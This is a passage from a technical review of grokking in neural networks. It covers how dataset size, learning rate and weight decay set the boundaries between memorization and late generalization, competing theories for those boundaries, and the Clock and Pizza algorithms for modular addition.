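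On large datasets, the networks learned the matrices before the much shorter random bits. As test accuracy began to rise, training accuracy on the matrices was close to the sum of test accuracy and accuracy on the random bits. Partial knowledge of the rule seems to help a network fit its training set, so a network can begin to generalize before it has finished memorizing.

Networks generalized fastest with an intermediate number of examples, and larger datasets slowed them down, except in multiplication. Experiments with simple cellular automata suggest that this is because small samples contain chance patterns, such as one answer being slightly more common, which can make it easier for the network to start learning the rule. When So and colleagues added such patterns to the training data, networks generalized faster on unchanged test data. In Liu and colleagues' theory, by contrast, more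 data makes the embeddings settle faster on average.

### A boundary that depends on the budget

So and colleagues define the critical size as the size of the smallest tested dataset with which any run reaches a given accuracy within 50,000 updates. Allowing more updates can lower this size, so it may differ from the size at which two circuits are equally efficient.

In Kataria's sweep, fewer than 60% of the configurations with a weight decay of 0.1 generalized within 150,000 steps, compared with nearly all of those at 1.0 or above. Varma and colleagues predict that weight decay doesn't affect how much data a network needs to generalize, but their prediction is about the end of training. Kataria's result could be consistent with it if networks with low weight decay generalize more slowly.

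Kataria also found that the time to generalization is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the data fraction, so halving the data makes it take about four times as long. If this held for arbitrarily small datasets, there would be no critical size, and the network would always generalize eventually. But Kataria's smallest data fraction was 0.3, well above the boundary in Varma and colleagues' experiments. Both theories imply that somewhere below 0.3, the time to generalization rises much more steeply or the network never generalizes.

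### How the boundary moves with the modulus

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers a third explanation, in which the amount of data changes which solutions are available to training. It describes each hidden unit's learning as a climb on a landscape. When the network trains on the full modular addition table, every peak of this landscape corresponds to a unit that responds to a single frequency, as in the circular algorithm. A proof for quadratic activations shows that these peaks survive with high probability if the training set contains on the order of P log P random examples. In an extreme case where all examples have the same answer, only memorizing peaks remain.

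Since the table for addition modulo P has P² entries, the fraction of it needed for training should fall roughly as (log P)/P. Doubling the modulus from 50 to 100 should reduce that fraction by about 40%. Experiments with several kinds of modular addition followed this trend. But Bi and colleagues' curves for different primes crossed near a common data fraction of about 0.4, which implies that the number of examples needed grows as P². The networks and training settings differed, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

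How the amount of data needed grows with the modulus P could help distinguish the theories. The constraint theory requires every number to appear in the training set, which takes about (P/2) ln P random pairs. The changing-landscape theory also predicts P log P growth, so confirming that trend wouldn't separate the two. The efficiency theory doesn't predict a trend until someone measures how each circuit's efficiency depends on P.

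Near the boundary, the landscape can have both generalizing and memorizing peaks, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. Among networks trained on 20% of the table modulo 127, those with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 generalized, while those with a learning rate of 0.005 memorized.

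## Why do weight decay and learning rate decide whether a network groks?

Even with enough data, a network may fail to generalize if its training settings are unsuitable. Liu and colleagues trained their toy model of addition on 45 of the 55 pairs of the numbers 0 to 9, about twice as many as it needs to determine the embeddings. They kept the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Their map of the results has four regions, which they call learning phases. Two are grokking and memorization. In the third, comprehension, the network generalizes soon after fitting the training pairs, and in the fourth, confusion, it doesn't fit them.

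Decoders with a high learning rate fell in the memorization phase when weight decay was weak and in the confusion phase when it was strong. The grokking phase lay between comprehension and memorization. Liu and colleagues found similar maps for a table of permutations, a transformer that adds modulo 53 and a classifier of handwritten digits.

Liu and colleagues explain the phase diagram by the same competition between embeddings and decoder. A decoder that learns fast gets ahead of the embeddings, unless strong weight decay limits what it can fit. This explanation is plausible, but it is only verbal and doesn't predict where the boundaries should be. It also leaves the role of weight decay unclear, since a moderate amount made the transformer generalize faster but didn't help the toy model. They suspect this is because the transformer's embeddings have many more dimensions.

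### How thresholds change the map

The boundaries also depend on how researchers define the regions. Tian and colleagues use the same four names but assign them by different rules. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) adds a class called forgetting, for networks that fit the training set and later lose the fit.

| | Liu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Pracher and colleagues |
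|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | Above 90% | At least 95% | Above 90% |
| When it counts | At any point in the first 100,000 steps | At the end of training | At the end of training |
| Condition for grokking | Test accuracy passes 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy | Test accuracy is below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95% | No delay required |
| Classes without generalization | Memorization, confusion | Memorization, confusion | Memorization, forgetting, no fitting |

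Suppose a network's training accuracy passes both 90% and 95% around step 2,000, when its test accuracy is 60%. Its test accuracy then passes both thresholds around step 6,000. Liu and colleagues would call this grokking, but Tian and colleagues would call it comprehension. If test accuracy is instead 20% at step 2,000 and passes both thresholds by step 2,800, the two labels swap. Pracher and colleagues would call both runs grokking.

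Small test sets make the labels more sensitive to the exact cutoff. In the toy model, only ten pairs remain for testing, so a network must get all ten right to exceed 90% accuracy. A network that gets nine right counts as memorizing, although it would count as generalizing if the rule were "at least 90%".

A single run can belong to three different classes, depending on the rule. One of Pracher and colleagues' example networks reached a training accuracy of 94.8% and ended at 20.4%, so it is classed as forgetting. With a threshold of 95%, it would be classed as confusion because it never fitted the training set. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, it would be classed as memorization, provided its test accuracy never passed 90%.

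### Why learning continues after the fit

Pracher and colleagues derive the boundaries from what happens after a network fits its training set. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table with a row and a column for every output on every training example. Each entry measures how much a small training step that raises one output also raises another. The network is learning new features if the kernel changes; otherwise it behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

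Each pattern of outputs across the training set has a strength k in this kernel. A larger k lets training change the outputs along that pattern faster. In modular addition, the useful patterns are waves that repeat around the circle of numbers, as in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. Such a wave extends over the whole table, so strengthening it also helps with the held-out entries.

The derivation assumes squared error, plain gradient descent and a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Write y for the size of the target along one wave and δ for the error, which is the network's output minus y. Two things change the error at every step. Training reduces it at a rate ηk. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, which shrinks the output by about 2ηλ because the output depends on the product of two layers of weights. With k in units that absorb the constant in front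 of the squared error, this gives

change in δ per step = −ηkδ − 2ηλ(y + δ).

The two effects balance when

δ = −2λy/(k + 2λ).

The network therefore produces only a fraction k/(k + 2λ) of the target, which is 90% when k is 18λ and half when k is 2λ. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the right answer only has to score highest. The waves that the network represents worst keep the largest relative error.

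This remaining error keeps acting on the weights, and in doing so it changes the kernel:

change in k per step = −ηaδ − 2ηλk.

The number a measures how strongly the error along a wave changes the strength of the same wave. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant, and that different waves don't affect each other much. A positive a agrees with their observations but doesn't follow from the form of the network. Since δ is negative, the first term then strengthens the wave, while weight decay weakens it. Inserting the balanced error gives

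change in k per step = 2ηλ(ay/(k + 2λ) − k).

Weight decay thus causes the error that strengthens useful features, but it also shrinks those features. Both effects are proportional to ηλ, so the learning rate η and weight decay λ affect the speed mainly through their product.

We can solve this equation when λ is small compared with k. If the strength is k₀ after the initial fit and the network generalizes at a strength k_g, the delay is

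(1/(4ηλ)) · ln((ay − k₀²)/(ay − k_g²)) steps.

Neither η nor λ appears in the logarithm, so halving either of them doubles the delay. The strength grows smoothly throughout, but test accuracy can still rise abruptly. Each held-out answer changes only when the correct score becomes the highest, and this may happen for many answers at a similar strength.

### Four limits on generalization

A network can fail to generalize for four reasons. For each, the table gives the condition the network has to meet and where the limit lies in Pracher and colleagues' map of networks with one hidden layer. T is the training budget, k_fit is the strength of a typical pattern needed to fit the training set, g is the fraction of the target that the fit requires, and k_max is the largest strength of any pattern.

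| What the network needs | Condition | Location in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | ηλT above a constant | ηλT ≈ 2.6 |
| Features that can grow far enough | λ < (ay − k_g²)/(2k_g) | λ ≈ 0.0007 |
| A fit to the training set | λ ≤ k_fit(1 − g)/(2g) | λ ≈ 0.0008 |
| Stable steps | η < 2/(k_max + 2λ) | η ≈ 19 at weak decay |

The time limit sets a boundary at η = constant/λ. Below it, the network has fitted the training set but its features are still growing when training stops.

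The limit on feature growth comes from the strength at which growth stops,

k* = √(λ² + ay) − λ,

which decreases as λ increases. If k* is below k_g, the network can't generalize however long it trains. Just before this limit, growth is already very slow near k_g, so the learning rate needed to generalize within the budget rises steeply. This makes the time boundary turn upwards.

Still stronger decay keeps the network from fitting even the training examples, because its outputs reach too small a fraction of the target. This may also explain forgetting, since the weights could fit the examples early in training and then lose that fit as decay shrinks them to their final size.

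Training becomes unstable for a different reason, when each step overshoots by more than the last. Near the balance, each step multiplies the deviation of the error by 1 − η(k + 2λ), so this happens when that factor is below −1. Pracher and colleagues use the kernel from early training in this formula, so it is only a local estimate.

The learning rate plays a different role in their map than in Liu and colleagues'. When all weights share one learning rate, raising it speeds up the slow growth of features and moves a network from memorization into grokking. When only the decoder's rate rises, the decoder learns even faster relative to the embeddings, and memorization becomes more likely. Memorization can therefore appear at low learning rates in one map and at high learning rates in another.

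### How well the theory fits the trained networks

To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 values of weight decay. Each network trained for 24,000 steps. They then trained 1,890 transformers on the same task for 60,000 steps, although transformers break the assumptions of the derivation. Both maps had a memorization region at small ηλ, a grokking region at intermediate values, and failures at strong decay or high learning rates.

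Pracher and colleagues took the shapes of the curves on these maps from the theory but calibrated their positions to the observed boundaries, so the agreement tests only the shapes. The shapes fit only roughly. On logarithmic axes, a boundary proportional to 1/λ has a slope of −1. At weak decay, the measured boundary had a slope of −1.17, while the calibrated curve had a slope of −0.90.

The calibrated values are also hard to take literally. They imply that the useful wave strengthens by only about 0.03% between the initial fit and generalization, at a speed 25 times lower than the equation gives. The limit on feature growth comes from the same calibration, and its value of 0.0007 is also the upper end of the range used for the fit. Pracher and colleagues treat these numbers as effective quantities and didn't compare them with measured kernels. All networks of each kind had the same starting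 weights and training examples, so the maps don't show how much the boundaries vary between runs.

The evidence for the timing is better. Among the networks that generalized, the step at which test accuracy started to rise was proportional to 1/(ηλ) across the grokking region. This result doesn't depend on the calibration, but it isn't evidence for growing features on its own, because linear models with fixed features can have the same timing.

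Two other experiments looked at the features themselves. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, periodic structure in the kernel kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of this time. Pracher and colleagues also trained 40 pairs of networks with identical starting weights and data. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The theory predicts a speedup, because a larger k₀ shortens the delay. But the penalty changed many patterns at once and may have passed on other information about the task.

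### When memorization means "not yet"

The time limit can be turned into a forecast. In the transformers that generalized, the median value of ηλ multiplied by the number of steps to 80% test accuracy was about 0.92. With η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, this means

0.92/0.0001 = 9,200 steps,

which is well within the budget of 60,000. With λ = 0.00001, it means 92,000 steps. The second network would count as memorizing even if it were on course to generalize 32,000 steps later. The true median is probably higher than 0.92, since it leaves out any networks that would have generalized after the budget ran out.

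The same calculation applies to two of Pracher and colleagues' example runs with one hidden layer. Their grokking example, with η ≈ 2.36 and λ ≈ 0.000118, reached 90% test accuracy at step 8,300, when the product of η, λ and the step count was about 2.3. Their memorization example, with η ≈ 0.87 and λ ≈ 0.000033, had a product of 0.69 when training stopped at step 24,000. If generalization requires the same product of 2.3, this run would generalize after about 81,000 steps.

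Much of the memorization region therefore probably consists of networks that would generalize with more training. With ten times as many steps, the time boundary would move to values of λ ten times smaller. But the limit on feature growth doesn't depend on the number of steps. According to the calibrated formulas, in a narrow range of weight decay between about 0.0007 and 0.0008, a network could fit its training set but would never generalize. A map coloured by final accuracy gives these networks the same colour as those that only need more steps.

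### Sweeps of weight decay

Other experiments test the timing in networks that the derivation doesn't cover. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time. The training used a different loss and AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight and applies weight decay separately. The learning rate was always 0.001. The table gives the number of steps until test accuracy on addition reached 90%, averaged over three random starts.

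| Weight decay λ | Steps to generalize | ηλ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |

From λ = 0.1 to 0.5, the product changes by only about 20% while the time changes sixfold. So the 1/λ law holds well here, but with a constant about ten times larger than in Pracher and colleagues' transformers. Using the law to predict a time in a new setting therefore requires at least one measured run. At λ = 1.0, generalization took longer than the law predicts from the other values.

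Xu divides these results into fast and slow regimes, with a possible critical value near λ = 0.3. The times alone can be explained without a critical value, because the 1/λ law predicts that they increase by a factor of 1.67 as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, close to the measured 1.75. Xu's other evidence is that the curvature of the loss changes strongly with weight decay at 0.5 and above but levels off below that.

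Without weight decay, Xu's networks never generalized within budgets of up to 250,000 steps. Under squared error, the theory predicts this because the error goes to zero after fitting, so nothing strengthens the features. But Tian and colleagues' standard run grokked without weight decay. It used the usual classification loss, which still fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 after training accuracy had reached 100%. A remaining error can therefore keep changing the weights without decay, and Pracher and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to the delay in such runs.

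A threshold in weight decay can also come from the training budget. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97, using 13 values of weight decay (λ). Almost none generalized when λ was far below 0.016, and nearly all did between 0.1 and 2.0. The time to generalize fell from 1,090 epochs (passes through the training set) at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2.0. At λ = 10, the network failed to generalize, and its attention heads, the parallel units that determine which inputs it draws on, all became identical.

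If the time is proportional to 1/λ, a network that needs 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 needs 10,000 at λ ≈ 0.011. In a separate experiment with a budget of 10,000 epochs, Verma placed the threshold for networks of the same size at 0.0077, with an uncertainty range of 0.0056 to 0.0106. The estimate is close, though the comparison isn't exact because that experiment combined four operations. Verma also calculates the threshold from how fast the weights shrink and gets 0.0124. This calculation relies on a constant fitted to one run, and only three of five random starts gave a value that agreed with the measured threshold.

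Verma also finds that the time to generalize fits (λ − λ_c)^(−0.757), where λ_c = 0.0158 is the threshold. This formula becomes infinite at λ_c, and in physics such exponents describe behaviour near a true transition. But if the threshold depends on when training stops, the time to generalize at λ_c is only about as long as the training budget. The exponent then describes a particular set of runs and would change with a longer budget.

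The threshold also depends on the architecture. With 10,000 epochs of training, it was about 0.051 for a network without attention, 0.037 for an LSTM and 0.014 for Mamba. The last two read their input one item at a time. Size mattered at the other end of the range. At λ = 1.0, a transformer with 0.82 million parameters generalized reliably, while one with 85 million collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

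Longer training can make a network lose its ability to generalize, as happened to four of the 20 networks Verma trained for 20,000 epochs. All five runs at λ = 0.1 kept the ability, but only three of the five at λ = 1.0 did. In one run, test accuracy fell to 46%. Liu and colleagues' rule would still count this run as having generalized because its accuracy once passed the threshold, but a rule based on final accuracy would not. In Pracher and colleagues' equation, features steadily approach a single stable strength, so the equation doesn't explain this late loss.

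### Does the size of the weights set the delay?

Weight decay also reduces the weight norm, which offers another explanation of the timing. If decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step and nothing opposes it, the norm falls from W₀ to W_c after

ln(W₀/W_c)/(ηλ) steps.

A network that had to reach a certain norm before generalizing would then have a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), as in the account based on features.

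Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm experiment tests this explanation. Once a network had memorized its examples, they held its norm at ρ times the norm at which freely trained networks generalize (about 55 at λ = 1). The table gives the median steps to 90% test accuracy for the lowest and highest of four learning rates, with 16 random starts each.

| Norm relative to free training (ρ) | Steps at η = 0.001 | Steps at η = 0.008 |
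|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

There is thus no single norm that a network has to reach, but the time grew roughly as

e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5.

Truong and colleagues found that the same α fitted four moduli between 41 and 71 when they measured ρ relative to the norm at which networks generalized freely for each modulus. The growth in the delay slowed above ρ ≈ 1.25. The delay also grew exponentially in a network with attention, with an α of about 15.

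These results again show that a limit on training steps can create a boundary in a phase diagram. At ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.001, none of the 16 networks generalized in the first 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues at first concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. By step 30,000, at least 12 of the networks had generalized.

The rescaling itself doesn't seem to cause the delay, since networks held at ρ = 1 took about as long as freely trained ones. The norm also has to stay high for the delay to occur. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

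In free training with λ = 3, the time to generalization varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates η, close to what the 1/η law predicts. With the norm held fixed, an eightfold increase in η shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. This suggests that much of the learning rate's usual effect comes from how quickly the norm can fall.

Truong and colleagues also argue that no setting of weight decay can produce the state of the slow, high-norm networks. Their own measurements cast doubt on this. They compared the held networks with free runs at weight decays from 1 to 8, but they also report that free runs with λ = 0.3 generalize at a norm of about 63, which is the norm at ρ = 1.15. If the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ, these runs should take about 13,600 steps, almost the same as the held networks' 13,426. Weak weight decay may therefore delay generalization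 because it keeps the norm high for longer. On sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on a few bits of the input, Truong and colleagues did find that holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay.

The norm can't be the whole explanation, though. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in a hidden layer to a standard size, so the scale of most weights has little effect on the output. In Truong and colleagues' network with layer normalization, the total norm varied widely at the point of generalization, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalization by a factor of at most about two. Only the norm of the final layer, which sets the scale of the output scores, consistently marked generalization. Yet the delays in Xu's transformers, which also use layer normalization, still follow the 1/λ law over most of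 the range.

### When the settings no longer matter

Learning rate and weight decay determine whether a network groks only if the dataset allows both memorizing and generalizing. Tian and colleagues mapped training outcomes across both settings for increasingly large datasets. They trained transformers to compute xʸ modulo 1997 on half of all pairs in which x and y were below a limit, which ranged from 97 to 1,997. As the limit rose, memorization disappeared and comprehension became more common, but grokking never appeared. It did appear at intermediate limits when the modulus was 997.

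Tian and colleagues explain this by comparing two sets of weight settings, those with low loss on the training examples and those with low loss on the held-out examples. With few training examples, many settings have low loss only on those examples, and a network can stay among them for a long time or permanently. More training examples rule out more of these settings. Once the two sets nearly coincide, a network that fits its training examples also generalizes, and the learning rate and weight decay only determine whether it can fit them.

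The maps are indirect evidence for this, since nobody can measure such sets of weights directly. As the datasets grew, the number of training steps also fell from 150,000 to about 62,000. Shorter training can't easily explain why memorization disappeared, because it should leave more networks in memorization, but it may have enlarged the region of confusion. Tian and colleagues also assumed part of that region. If a network failed at two successive values of weight decay, they marked all stronger values at that learning rate as confusion without training networks there.

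## Can different mechanisms produce the same phase diagram?

Pracher and colleagues derive the boundary between memorization and grokking from features that keep growing after the network fits its training data. Linear models have no such features, but they can also generalize late, and maps of their training outcomes have many of the same boundaries. One region of a map can also contain networks that seem to compute their answers in different ways.

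### Late generalization in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that such a model can grok when trained by gradient descent with weight decay, a setting known as ridge regression. The right answers come from a teacher, a second linear model with fixed weights.

Suppose the model has d weights and only T training examples, with T smaller than d. The examples then span at most T of the d directions in which the weights can vary. The training error depends only on the weights along these directions, and gradient descent adjusts them quickly. Along all other directions, only weight decay acts, so after t steps the starting weights have shrunk to

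(1 − ηλ)^t

of their original size. New inputs usually extend into these unseen directions. Until the random starting weights have decayed, they add errors to the model's answers on new inputs but not on the training examples.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. A rough calculation shows the size of the delay. Along the slowest of the seen directions, the error shrinks by about 0.5% per step, so the training loss should fall from 0.5 to 0.01 within about 400 steps. The unseen directions initially add about 0.9 to the test loss, and this part reaches 0.01 after

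ln(0.9/0.01)/(2ηλ) ≈ 22,500 steps.

The proof guarantees at least about 12,000 steps for these settings, and the measured times followed the predicted 1/λ trend.

If we stop every run after B steps, the boundary between memorization and grokking is at ηλB ≈ 2.25. In Pracher and colleagues' map of networks with one hidden layer, it was at ηλB ≈ 2.6. Both boundaries have the same 1/λ shape, but the similarity of the two values is a coincidence, because the constant depends on the starting weights and the loss threshold.

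The threshold for generalization is easy to meet in this experiment. The teacher's weights are so small that a model that always answers zero would have a test loss of about 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The model passes once its random starting weights have decayed, and it doesn't have to learn anything about the unseen directions. The theorem also covers teachers with larger weights if the training set is large enough.

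### A data boundary without features

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a similar model and found a boundary along the data axis. Write r for the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If the training inputs have variance ν along some direction, the error along that direction contributes, up to a constant,

ν·e^(−4ηνt) to the training loss and e^(−4ηνt) to the test loss.

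Directions with a small ν take longest to learn. They hardly affect the training loss, but they count as much as any other direction in the test loss, so the test loss falls later than the training loss.

When r is above 1, some directions have ν = 0. Without weight decay, the model never learns them, and the test loss levels off at a share 1 − 1/r of its starting value. When r is below 1, the model always generalizes eventually. If an answer must be very precise to count as correct, the delay is about

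ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²) steps.

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes this almost 80 times longer. As the training set grows, the model therefore goes from memorization to grokking to nearly immediate generalization, in the same order as networks that learn modular addition. The memorization boundary is at one training example per input.

Weight decay adds two more boundaries. For r below 1 and weak decay, the final test loss is 1/(1 − r)² times the final training loss, or 100 times at r = 0.9. Over some range of weight decay, the model therefore fits its training examples but never generalizes. Stronger decay keeps it from fitting even the training examples. Pracher and colleagues attribute two similar limits to how far features can grow and how much of the target the network can produce.

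Levi and colleagues drew phase diagrams of the delay across r, weight decay and the number of outputs. They count an answer as correct once its squared error falls below a threshold, and they argue that the sudden rise in accuracy is an artifact of this definition, because nothing special happens to the model when the error crosses the threshold. Xu and colleagues also found that test loss declined smoothly, and the familiar plateau appeared only when they measured the share of answers within a threshold.

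Other simple models grok too. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples, and finds that adding irrelevant input dimensions lengthens the delay. In Levi and colleagues' model, extra input dimensions would also lengthen the delay by raising r, as long as r stays below 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without any regularization.

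These results don't show that networks grok modular addition for the same reason. No linear model of the raw inputs can represent modular addition, so a network needs nonlinear features, whether fixed or learned. Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a ReLU network and found that its delay depended on the settings in much the same way. But the correct output in their task was always zero, so the network had no useful features to learn. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the 1/(ηλ) timing alone can't settle this, so they base their case on measurements of the kernel.

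### Neurons that jump one by one

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) explain the boundary by a jump in individual neurons. They measure this jump with an order parameter q, the overlap between one neuron's input weights and the direction that the target depends on. For modular addition, q is the strength of one wave in the neuron's weights. They add random noise to every training step and study the distribution of weights after very long training.

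This distribution depends on a cost function S(q) like the one for first-order transitions. At first the neurons scatter around q = 0. With more data or less noise, the outer dips become as deep as the central one, and some neurons jump to them.

Each neuron that jumps reduces the remaining error, which weakens the push on the others to jump. The dips therefore stay level with each other over a range of conditions, and the network contains both neurons that have jumped and neurons that have not. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour that condenses into droplets as its volume shrinks. The droplets relieve the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist for a while. In the last phase, all neurons have jumped.

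To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes on a cubic polynomial. The measured distribution of q came closer to the predicted one as the networks got larger. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically with P = 401. The mixed phase ran from a noise level of about 0.227 down to about 0.175, and the error fell by about 30% over that range.

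The theory predicts when useful features appear but doesn't explain why generalization is delayed. It describes the end of training, and its main approximation replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. The theory therefore has no memorization region in the usual sense.

A first-order transition can look gradual if neurons jump at different points, because an average over the network then changes smoothly. Bi and colleagues didn't find two separate groups of runs in their study of modular addition, but this doesn't count against the theory, which predicts two groups of neurons within each network.

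### Low-loss regions that come to overlap

Tian and colleagues argue that memorization and grokking depend on weight settings that fit only the training examples. If so, both should become rarer as datasets grow. They also drew maps for xʸ modulo P with seven values of P from 97 to 1,997. As P grew, memorization disappeared and comprehension spread, while grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values of P.

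This agrees with their account, but other theories predict a similar shift. Half of the table contains about 4,700 examples at P = 97 and about two million at P = 1,997. Varma and colleagues argue that networks memorize less efficiently as examples are added, so memorization should become less likely as P grows. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* predicts that a network needs on the order of P log P examples to learn modular addition, and half of the table exceeds that number by a wider margin as P grows. The tables for different P also have different answers, so the maps don't isolate the effect of adding data.

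Tian and colleagues ran a more specific test involving the order of the two numbers in addition modulo 97. With random splits of the table, their networks grokked fully when trained on 45% of it but not on 40%. They then trained networks on half the table and varied how often a + b and b + a fell on the same side of the split. The networks grokked when 60% of the pairs were on the same side, but not when 70% were.

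These thresholds nearly coincide if we count the unordered pairs that appear in training in at least one order. Grokking began when training covered between 64% and 70% of these pairs in the first experiment, and between 65% and 68% in the second. The share of distinct pairs covered therefore seems to be a better control parameter than the data fraction. This count is compatible with any of the other accounts, so it doesn't favour theirs.

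The account is harder to test where it relies on task difficulty and model capacity. Tian and colleagues use these to explain why grokking was absent from the maps with the modulus fixed at 1,997 and returned at 997, but they measured neither. They also searched directly for settings that fit only the training set, by lowering the training loss while raising the test loss. On the smallest dataset, training accuracy was nearly perfect and test accuracy was close to zero. On the largest, training accuracy was also close to zero, so the search may have failed to train the network.

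### Observations that could separate the accounts

All of these accounts place some boundary between success and failure, and several agree on which way it moves. The following observations would count against them:

| Account | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Slow directions with fixed features (Levi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues) | Useful features keep changing after the fit, and the network doesn't generalize if they are frozen |
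| Growing features (Pracher and colleagues) | A network groks although its kernel stays the same after the fit |
| Jumps in single neurons (Rubin and colleagues) | In ever larger networks, all neurons' overlaps leave zero together and gradually |
| Misaligned low-loss regions (Tian and colleagues) | Networks grok where a search that trains well finds no settings that fit only the training set |

Pracher and colleagues measured kernel changes in modular addition, which provides half of the first observation. Freezing the kernel after the fit could provide the other half. Measuring only accuracy can't provide any of these observations, even on a finer grid of learning rate and weight decay.

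### Two ways to add on a circle

Accuracy can also hide differences between networks that all succeed. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms for modular addition. Both place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/P

and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. On an ordinary clock, with P = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart.

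The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. It adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, this gives 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply them:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

with a similar formula for the sine. Attention can provide the multiplication, because the amount that each position contributes depends on the input. The score for a possible answer c is then

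cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, whose sum is also 1 modulo 12, is at 195°, 0.97 from the centre. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one such line, and the lines for the different answers divide the circle like cuts through a pizza.

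The network can double the angle without multiplying, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The algorithm has trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is near the centre. On a clock, the midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

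### A sweep in which accuracy stays the same

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so both changes have the same effect and the measure is close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, and the measure is lower.
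- Distance irrelevance takes the scores of the correct answers and measures how much they vary among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to their variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, whose scores depend on the difference, and high for the Clock.

A typical network with constant attention had a symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while one with standard attention had 0.33 and 0.85. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

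The next experiment varied how much attention can depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention matrix M by

αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. The control parameter α, which they call the attention rate, goes from 0 for constant attention to 1 for standard attention. The other control parameter was the width, from 32 to 512. They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the table modulo 59 and kept only runs that reached 100% test accuracy.

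A map of these runs coloured by accuracy would have a single region, but a map coloured by either of the two measures has a Pizza region at low attention rates and a Clock region at high ones. The boundary is nearly straight and moves to higher attention rates as the width grows. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, which favours the Pizza, but they don't derive the boundary from this explanation. They did find a Pizza in a network with standard attention and a width of 1,024, outside the range of the sweep, but only after several tries.

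The map leaves out most of the successful networks. Among the transformers with perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out their algorithms.

A run's region can also depend on when training stops. In a network with standard attention, the Pizza's pattern appeared early and then gradually faded. Some networks near the boundary may combine both algorithms, using different ones on different circles.

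### Is the Clock a separate mechanism?

Later work supports the Pizza algorithm more than the distinction between it and the Clock. Zhong and colleagues had relied mainly on the network's outputs to confirm that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies how the layer after attention does the doubling, and distinguishes the Pizza from the Clock by the extra factor in the Pizza's scores.

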